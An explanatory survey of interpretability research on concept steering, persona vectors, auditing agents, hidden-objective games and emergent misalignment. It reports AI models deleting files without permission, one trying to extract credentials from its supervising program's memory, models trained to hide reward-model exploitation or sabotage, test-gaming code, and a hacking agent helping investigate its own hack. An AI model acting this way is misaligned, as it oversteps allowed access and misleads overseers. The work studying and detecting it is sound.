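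Agreement between methods helps most when the methods could fail in different ways. Makelov and colleagues used two methods to find the direction in GPT-2's residual stream that carries the name-position signal. They trained one direction with distributed alignment search, using only its effect on the answer. They calculated the other from the attention heads that read the signal, as the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names. The two directions were highly similar, and patching the second changed 45.1 per cent of the answers, although it had not been trained to do so. This comparison was possible because earlier researchers had worked out which heads to examine, which nobody has done for most concepts in large models.

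## Can behaviour be changed reliably by editing concepts?

Editing a model's activations can change its behaviour, but in most comparisons so far, telling the model what to do works better and does less harm. Someone who wants a model to stop deleting files without permission needs to know whether an edit works, what else it changes, and whether a prompt or finetuning would work better. They may not care whether the model normally uses the concept they edit.

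### Adding a vector and projecting one out

Let x be an activation and v a direction of length 1. Steering adds the direction at a strength α, while projection removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

steering: x′ = x + αv

projection: x′ = x − (v·x)v

Suppose x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so the score v·x is 2. Projection subtracts 2v, which leaves (0.8, −0.6) with a score of 0. Steering with a negative α also weakens a concept, but it subtracts the same amount whether or not the concept is present. With α = −5, the activation becomes (−1, −3) and the score falls to −3, which may be lower than any score the model produces on its own. Researchers who steer with SAE features often clamp them instead, as in the Golden Gate demonstration. They set a feature's strength to α at every token by adding (α − f)d, where f is the feature's current strength and d is its direction.

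Too much steering ruins the text. In the example, suppose (0.8, −0.6) carries everything else the model uses to choose its next word, such as the grammar of the sentence and the user's question. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so adding a long steering vector shrinks this other information.

| Edit | Activation | Score along v | Length of the rest, with the whole rescaled to 1 |
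|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.45 |
| Steering, α = 5 | (5, 5) | 7 | 0.14 |
| Steering, α = 20 | (14, 17) | 22 | 0.05 |
| Projection | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.00 |

Steering also usually adds the same vector at every position, so it promotes the same words throughout, but a fluent sentence needs different words at different positions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from Google's Gemma-2. When steered with a hair feature at a well-chosen strength, the model continued the prompt "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it kept repeating the word "hair".

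The usable range of edit strengths can be narrow. In Anthropic's experiments on evaluation awareness, the limit was about a tenth of the typical length of an activation.

### Steering, prompting and finetuning compared

The researchers behind *AXBENCH* took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features and generated 144 training examples for each. They then gave two Gemma-2 models ordinary instructions while trying to make them bring in the concept. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

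score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3/(½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a response that only repeats "hair" scores zero. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers put that prompt before the instruction.

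The table gives averages over two layers in each model. LoRA finetunes a small set of added weights, and LoReFT learns a more flexible edit to the activations. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
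| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Logistic probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Logistic probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts and the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with the training data also greatly improved detection without improving steering. For every method with an adjustable strength, stronger steering made the responses less relevant to the instruction.

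Model size also mattered. In the smaller Gemma, ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer scored 0.633, close to prompting at 0.698. In the larger one, prompting rose to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 did no better than in the smaller one. If larger models generally follow instructions better, steering has to improve to keep up with prompting.

### Replies from SAE researchers

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Many features mainly detect words in the input, and these steer the model less well than features that promote particular words in the output. For example, one feature that responded to "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

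To find such features, they amplified each candidate on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely its associated words became. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. They discarded features that scored low on this measure and repeated the steering test on the larger Gemma.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported by *AXBENCH* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
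| SAE, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, best features only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The best features scored about three times as high as SAEs had in *AXBENCH*, but less than twice as high as all features did in the new test. Part of the improvement must therefore come from something in the set-up other than the selection of features. Discarding a feature also discards its concept, so the filtered scores probably cover concepts that are easier to steer.

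Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels instead. They matched SAE features with users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking and law. They kept the best-matching pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several of the sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score. It was still behind prompting, which also did better with the new, simpler labels. The result shows that well-labelled features can steer a model, but the researchers started from features that fitted a tag, and a user who starts from a concept may not find a feature that fits it.

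Selecting too few features can also make steering less effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Features that pointed in similar directions to a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well. Feature splitting may therefore leave useful parts of a concept in features that are not selected.

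Jørgensen and Hansen note that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, because these models were trained to follow instructions. This objection does not help someone choosing a method. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, and consider it more useful for checking what a feature represents than for products.

### Exact wording and side effects

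How well steering works also depends on how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets at three levels of detail. For example, a model might have to sound autonomous, stress that its decisions are its own, or use the word "self-authored". The table gives the personality results for Gemma-2-9B, scored with a harmonic mean like the one above but on a scale from 0 to 4.

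| Method | Broad trait | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for the two broader kinds of target. Difference of means failed completely on exact wording, probably because a constant push towards a style does not make a model produce one rare word at the right moment. Prompting averaged 3.12 across personality, sentiment and language style, compared with 1.98 for difference of means, and most of the gap came from exact wording.

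These benchmarks measure few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models and also tested the models' knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. In both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did also had more side effects overall.

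Heyman and Vandeputte developed the closest competitor in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), where they trained steering to imitate how a prompt changes the activations. The steering strength varies from token to token. One version, A-PSR, outperformed prompting on the *AXBENCH* score. The table shows how A-PSR and other methods changed the smaller Gemma's responses. Concept and relevance are each rated from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

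| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Most of the 13 methods the researchers compared introduced the concept about as well in the other languages as in English, but 11 of them reduced relevance more in the other languages.

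Steering still has some advantages over prompting. A user can adjust its strength continuously, and A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did. Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they depended on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model slightly. The researchers suspect that the concepts overlap, so changing one also changes the others.

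### Persona vectors

Steering suits character traits better than exact wording because traits are broad targets. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which an automated procedure extracts from a written description of a trait. The procedure takes the difference between the mean activations from two groups of responses, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For a trait such as "flatters the user", the model would play a flatterer in one group and avoid flattery in the other.

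The score along the vector can then serve as a monitor, for example to check whether finetuning has made a model more flattering. Steering with a negative strength after finetuning can suppress the trait without retraining. To prevent an unwanted trait from developing, Chen and colleagues also added its vector during finetuning and removed it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the flattery in the training examples, gradient descent should change the weights less to produce it.

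The textbook also describes later work that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them by adding and subtracting. In Hewitt's experiments, the sum of two steering vectors had an unrelated effect, which is a reason to test each combination.

Steering with a vector named after a desirable trait can have undesirable effects. Researchers at Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript off just before the action and had an earlier version of the model continue it under steering. Persona vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often, as did vectors for frustration and paranoia. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors made destructive actions more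 common.

The same pattern appeared without steering. Activations along the positive emotion vectors were higher before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think, and activations along the negative and cautious vectors were lower. This makes it less likely that the steering effects came only from adding vectors the model would not produce itself.

### When a concept is also a reason to refrain

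In another session, the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials. When the user objected that the model had done this before, it searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

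Suppressing the feature reduced the model's search for credentials, and the model continued the task by ordinary means. Strong amplification also reduced the search, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. If the feature simply caused risky behaviour, amplification should have increased the search. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misaligned actions more common, and refusals replaced them only at higher strengths.

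Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness, so a small increase activates the idea of the act, while a large one triggers guilt or refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which supports this explanation. But the similarity was weak, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

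If this explanation is right, the concept of risk is part of why the model refrains, so suppressing it could make the model less safe in some situations. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that suppressing the risk features made the model more aggressive, but suppression had the opposite effect in the experiment that Anthropic published. The evidence that the concept can restrain the model comes from amplifying it.

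Researchers therefore cannot tell from a feature's label whether to strengthen or weaken it, and the right choice may depend on how strong the edit is and on the situation. The effects of individual features also often changed during post-training, so researchers would need to retest an edit on each new version of the model.

### Lasting changes to the weights

Steering works only while someone keeps editing the activations, whereas a change to the weights lasts. In early work on fact editing, researchers changed a small part of a model's weights so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that where a fact was located did not predict where editing worked best, although editing a fact where the model stored it had seemed natural. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described may help explain this mismatch.

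Developers could also penalise a model during training whenever a probe detects an unwanted concept. However, as Astral Codex Ten points out, this may move the concept to where the probe does not detect it instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning suggest a similar risk.

Other training methods, such as counterfactual reflection training, which changed what a model would say about its situation, do not penalise an internal signal. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, retrain a model so that a harmful concept becomes easier to erase. They argue that erasing harmful concepts without damaging the model's useful abilities is possible if concepts are linear, but infeasible in the general, non-linear case. They therefore rewrite the training data so that each response first identifies any unsafe concept in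 the request and then decides how to answer.

This training simplifies the boundary between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, so linear edits work better. In tests with several editing methods and models, the training substantially reduced the success of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks and preserved performance in mathematics and coding. Some of the added safety could come from the new reasoning step rather than cleaner erasure.

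Guide Labs builds named concepts into the model's architecture. In its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, the score of every output word is a weighted sum of concept activations, so the effect of an edit on those scores is known in advance. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not include prompting or finetuning, so it does not show whether a model designed for editing is easier to control than an ordinary one that follows instructions.

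## Can AI agents carry out the discovery themselves?

AI agents can already run many interpretability experiments without help, but they often miss things that researchers have planted in a model for them to find. The task gets harder as people leave more of the work to the agent. Describing a feature that somebody has already chosen is easiest. Finding the features relevant to a stated question, such as which ones respond to Spanish, is harder, and investigating a model without being told what to look for is hardest.

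### Describing a chosen feature

Agents extend the ordinary labelling pipeline by testing each description on new texts and revising it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four roles, all played by GPT-5. An explainer reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several descriptions. For each description, a designer writes a new text that should activate the feature if the description is correct. An analyzer examines the activation the text produced. A reviewer then accepts the description, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and asks for another test.

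The existing description of one feature in Qwen3-4B covered all English contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested the feature on sentences with "won't" and "don't". The feature stayed inactive, so SAGE narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the ordinary pipeline on ten features from each of four layers in three models. In the first test, a language model wrote new sentences from the description alone. The share of sentences that strongly activated the feature averaged 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for the ordinary pipeline. In the second test, simulation, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for the ordinary pipeline. SAGE gained more on the first test, which resembles its own procedure of keeping a description if texts based on it activate the feature.

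*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which adds controls. For each hypothesis about a feature, InterpAgent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them through the model and calculates seven scores. Two scores compare the activations on the two sets. They are the p-value of a t-test and Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread. For example, if the averages are 6 and 2 and the spread is 2, then d = 2. The other five are detection, fuzzing, a rating of how well each text fits the hypothesis, the similarity between numerical summaries of the hypothesis and the texts, and a language model's overall judgement.

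InterpAgent ranks the hypotheses on each score and averages the ranks. It then uses the weakest scores to decide what to change. Poor detection, for example, suggests that a description is too broad. The table shows how often one of up to four revisions ranked above the original description, for each model used to write them.

| Model | Features | Revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
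| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves descriptions, but each original was compared with as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time. By that standard, Gemini and Claude gained almost nothing from revision. GPT-4o mini's originals came first in 36.6 per cent of cases, more than twice as often as its average revision. The same scores were used to guide the revisions and to pick the best description, which should have favoured the revisions. A fairer test would compare the original with the one description the agent returns, using scores the agent never saw.

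The scores are also noisy. One feature responded to informal French, which all four revisions mentioned but the original description had missed. Two of the revisions were worded almost identically, yet one had a Cohen's d of 2.53 and the other −0.72, probably because the agent had written different test prompts for each.

On another feature, revision made the descriptions worse. The two starting descriptions were "coding snippets and equations" and terms from medical research. The revised descriptions moved to pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, and all of them ranked below both starting descriptions. InterpAgent flagged the feature as polysemantic instead of settling on one description.

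### Finding features for a stated question

A second part of InterpAgent, called FeatureFinder, looks for features that distinguish one group of prompts from others. It works in five steps:

1. It records how strongly every feature responds to each prompt in a labelled set, such as 500 prompts in each of several languages.
2. It rescales these activations, reduces them to at most 200 dimensions, and links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours. Prompts with many links between them form a cluster.
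3. For each feature, a rank test compares the activations in one group with those in all the others.
4. It corrects the p-values for the number of tests and discards features for which the difference is small.
5. A language model screens the remaining candidates for relevance.

The correction is necessary because in a dictionary of 16,000 features, about 16 would pass a test at p < 0.001 by chance. FeatureFinder uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m values with:

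limit = (i/m) × q

Here q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.2, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the method keeps the first three. It drops the fourth, although 0.045 would have passed an uncorrected test at 0.05.

Few candidates pass the final screening. For five language families, FeatureFinder returned 8,353 candidates, and the language model kept 69, or 0.8 per cent. The share ranged from 0.2 per cent for Semitic languages to 4.0 per cent for Germanic ones. For Python code, mathematical notation and harmful content, 13 features passed across three layers of Gemma-2-2B.

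The clusters did not match the true languages closely enough to be used alone. They scored 0.315 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.13 or less for two standard methods. In a smaller test with 17 languages, the default settings produced 271 clusters and scored 0.024. FeatureFinder therefore needs a person to supply the groups, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave discovery without labels to future work.

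The best check on FeatureFinder used the small weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained, because researchers had already worked out some of these models' circuits by hand. Given 16 categories of Python code, FeatureFinder found two of the four neurons that researchers had identified as important for closing quotation marks. This took under two minutes, compared with about a day for a researcher. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks. FeatureFinder looks for differences between categories, so it can't find a feature that they share, even if the computation depends on it.

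### The hidden-objective game

When nobody knows what is wrong with a model, there are no groups to compare. To test whether agents can still find the problem, researchers use auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and the auditors look for it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor wins by finding the motive common to these behaviors, not just a single behavior such as adding chocolate to recipes. Three of four human teams won, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

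In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an agent given the same game won 13 per cent of the time. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, but it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42 per cent when many agents ran in parallel and another agent combined their findings. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so agents may win less often on an unfamiliar model.

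The interpretability tool in these experiments, an SAE, helped only when the researchers had trained it on the same documents as the model, so it may have worked as an indirect way to search the training data. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training both an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game.

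Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of runs when they had an NLA, and in less than 3 per cent when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA on the response. The NLA's descriptions mentioned known biases of reward models.

This is the clearest case of an interpretability tool helping an agent find something it would otherwise have missed, but the researchers' prior knowledge also helped. They took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also did not help agents find significantly more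 of the individual biases.

### AuditBench

A tool that works on one planted goal may fail on others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. The models learned the behaviour either from documents describing it or from example conversations. The researchers then trained them not to confess by having them imitate evasive answers, and for some models they also penalised confessions.

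The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if at least one guess was right. The table shows the average success rate when the researchers added a single tool to ordinary chat.

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
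| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose opening the agent supplies, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's activations. The five tools that use them, including an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle, helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and evasive answers. Agents' average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with the tools. The rate stayed at about 34 per cent on models trained on conversations and evasive answers. On models whose training had penalised confessions, agents with these tools did nearly four percentage points worse than agents without them.

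Individual cases varied much more. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, the agent found this once in 16 runs with chat alone, 8 times with an SAE and 14 times with an activation oracle. The SAE had shown features for AI governance, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. But the agent found it 15 times with each of two tools that did not use activations.

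Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents did not always act on what their tools revealed. One model the agents investigated cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The SAE surfaced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. They also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a second model's help, the agent never used it.

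This benchmark does not penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses, but in a real audit somebody would have to investigate each one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did test for false alarms in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

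### The cost of describing every feature

Cost is unlikely to stop a large company from describing features automatically. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent made 13 calls and used about 17,000 tokens per feature, which cost $0.0061. A single description without revision cost $0.0002. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando projected that the more capable GPT-5.4 would cost $0.124 per feature.

For the number of features, we can use two figures from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). The company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Multiplying gives:

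| Method | Cost per feature | 30 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description, no revision | $0.0002 | $6,000 | $200,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $183,000 | $6.1 million |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4 | $0.124 | $3.7 million | $124 million |

The last row is probably too low. The same projection estimated $0.0019 per feature for GPT-4o mini, less than a third of the measured cost. Correcting for this would raise the totals to about $12 million and $400 million. But only about 12 million entries in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary were live, and dead ones need no description.

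The running time is manageable too. InterpAgent took 176 seconds per feature, so processing 30 million features one at a time would take about 5.3 billion seconds, or about 168 years. With 10,000 agents working in parallel, it would take about six days.

These estimates leave out the cost of training the dictionary and of running the model to collect examples. They also cover only descriptions of individual features. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, and working out how features combine in them is a much larger job.

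### Amodei's timetable and the checking bottleneck

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also strongly expected researchers to have an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, meaning a scan that reveals a wide range of faults even in very advanced models. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

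In the published tests from 2026, auditing agents fell well short of the 2027 target. Auditors using the best activation-reading tool found the motive in about one in seven runs of the hidden-objective game, and on AuditBench such tools helped with only some of the models. But these auditors were small or mid-sized models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may make better use of the same tools. Anthropic already uses auditing agents and NLAs to examine its models before release, so part of the plan is in routine use, though not yet reliable.

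One objection to such forecasts is that agents can produce hypotheses cheaply, but checking them remains slow and expensive. A language model can write a plausible description of almost any direction, even one chosen arbitrarily. Paulo and colleagues estimate that even scoring descriptions by fuzzing costs about 34 times as much as writing them.

Experience with AuditBench suggests the opposite. Sheshadri and colleagues found it easy to check whether evidence supported a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. The difference probably depends on what is being checked. An agent can check whether a model flatters its users by asking it a few questions, but it needs interventions and controls to check whether a certain feature causes the flattery.

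Parallel runs make checking more important. If each run has a 13 per cent chance of finding the answer, ten independent runs include at least one success 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But somebody still has to recognise the one or two correct reports among the ten.

### Errors and bias in the investigator

Running more agents does not remove errors that they all share. If five agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time. But if the agents are copies of one model and misread the same cases, the vote is still wrong 20 per cent of the time.

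Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a shared bias of this kind. Their agents assumed that a model's bad behaviour must come from the later stages of training. When the agents could search all the training data, they looked mainly there and often missed the invented Oxford study, which was in the earlier data. Agents that could search only the earlier data did better.

Agents also fit what they find to familiar categories. One AuditBench model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. An agent that describes features may make the same mistake with a concept that has no common name. If the agent also writes the test prompts and judges the results, as in InterpAgent, the tests may repeat the misunderstanding.

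Tools can also introduce false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating these false reports.

More seriously, the investigator could mislead people on purpose. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes an investigation of a hack carried out by AI agents. Researchers had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents to do it, including one that had taken part in the hack. One of the researchers, Cotra, said they did not believe it had deceived them but could not confirm this.

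That investigation dealt with messages and written reasoning, but a similar problem would arise with an agent that interprets activations, because people cannot read millions of its reports. InterpAgent logs every prompt, score and intervention, so a person can rerun a sample of its experiments. Rerunning them would expose invented measurements, but not a hypothesis the agent had avoided testing.

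## Are some internal concepts agents?

Researchers who find a feature for a villain or a helpful assistant sometimes describe it as a character living inside the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "agency" to mean roughly having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. With that definition, we can separate four claims about a language model.

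| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| The model represents agents | It keeps track of what two characters in a story want |
| The model writes as an agent | It answers as a helpful assistant with fairly stable preferences |
| A feature controls which agent the model writes as | Amplifying one direction makes the assistant sound like a villain |
| A feature is itself an agent | One part of the network has its own goal and plans how to reach it |

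Researchers have good evidence that models represent agents and write as them, and that some features influence which character a model writes as. Their experiments do not show that any feature pursues a goal of its own.

### Characters in a text predictor

Keeping track of what people in a text want and know helps to predict what they will say or do. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by a model that had no assistant training. In the story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models are models of agents in this sense, because they infer what the author of a text believes and wants and use this to predict the next words.

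Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) proposed treating a chatbot's replies as role play. They describe the chatbot as simulating a range of possible characters, some more probable than others (summarised in Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*).

The persona selection model builds on these ideas. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to write as a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

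In the strictest version of this view, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model starts out 99 per cent confident that the Assistant is honest and gives a 1 per cent probability to its being malicious. An honest programmer inserts a security flaw that nobody asked for in 1 per cent of cases, and a malicious one in 50 per cent. After one example of such code, the probability of malice is:

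(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After two examples, the probability is 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it about equally often, and the probability would have stayed near 1 per cent.

Experiments match this pattern. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models finetuned to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment. Other researchers finetuned models on the same kind of code but changed the prompts to request it, and those models did not become broadly misaligned.

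The view also explains some odd behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when asked why humans crave sugar. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it filled in "making paperclips", a common AI goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal, so the model probably took it from such stories.

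Critics object that attributing goals to a language model misdescribes it, because it is a function that turns a list of tokens into probabilities, and a function doesn't want anything. However, one could also describe a brain with equations, and that would not show that its owner has no goals. Marks and colleagues partly agree with the critics, since they consider it risky to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to a character it writes.

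A more specific objection is that the theory can explain away failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 once worked out that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, as an author might. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour is explained as a failed portrayal, very little evidence could count against it.

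The theory is easier to test through its practical advice. Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant much as one would about a person, and asking what kind of character would give a certain answer. For example, a developer may want a model to keep its instructions secret. The model could deny knowing of any instructions, or say that it can't disclose them. Both answers protect the secret, but the theory predicts that training the model to give the first answer will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

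### The "toxic persona" feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for what changes inside a model when it becomes broadly misaligned. They finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with incorrect answers, each set covering one subject, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

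They then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the models' activations before and after finetuning. They chose 1,000 features that had become more active on 44 test prompts, steered with each one, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the largest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models.

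The concept's activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, before the usual test detected any misalignment. Finetuning a misaligned model on only 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers also produced misalignment, and the model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and gives the model no malicious text to imitate, so the model probably already had a representation of such a character.

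These results are strong evidence that a feature can influence which character a model writes as, but they do not show that one feature contains the whole character. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model suggest illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models finetuned on different data misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effects of any single feature.

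*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of responses and made misaligned ones behave almost normally. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining, although a stronger test would be to remove such stories and retrain the model.

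### The direction for the Assistant

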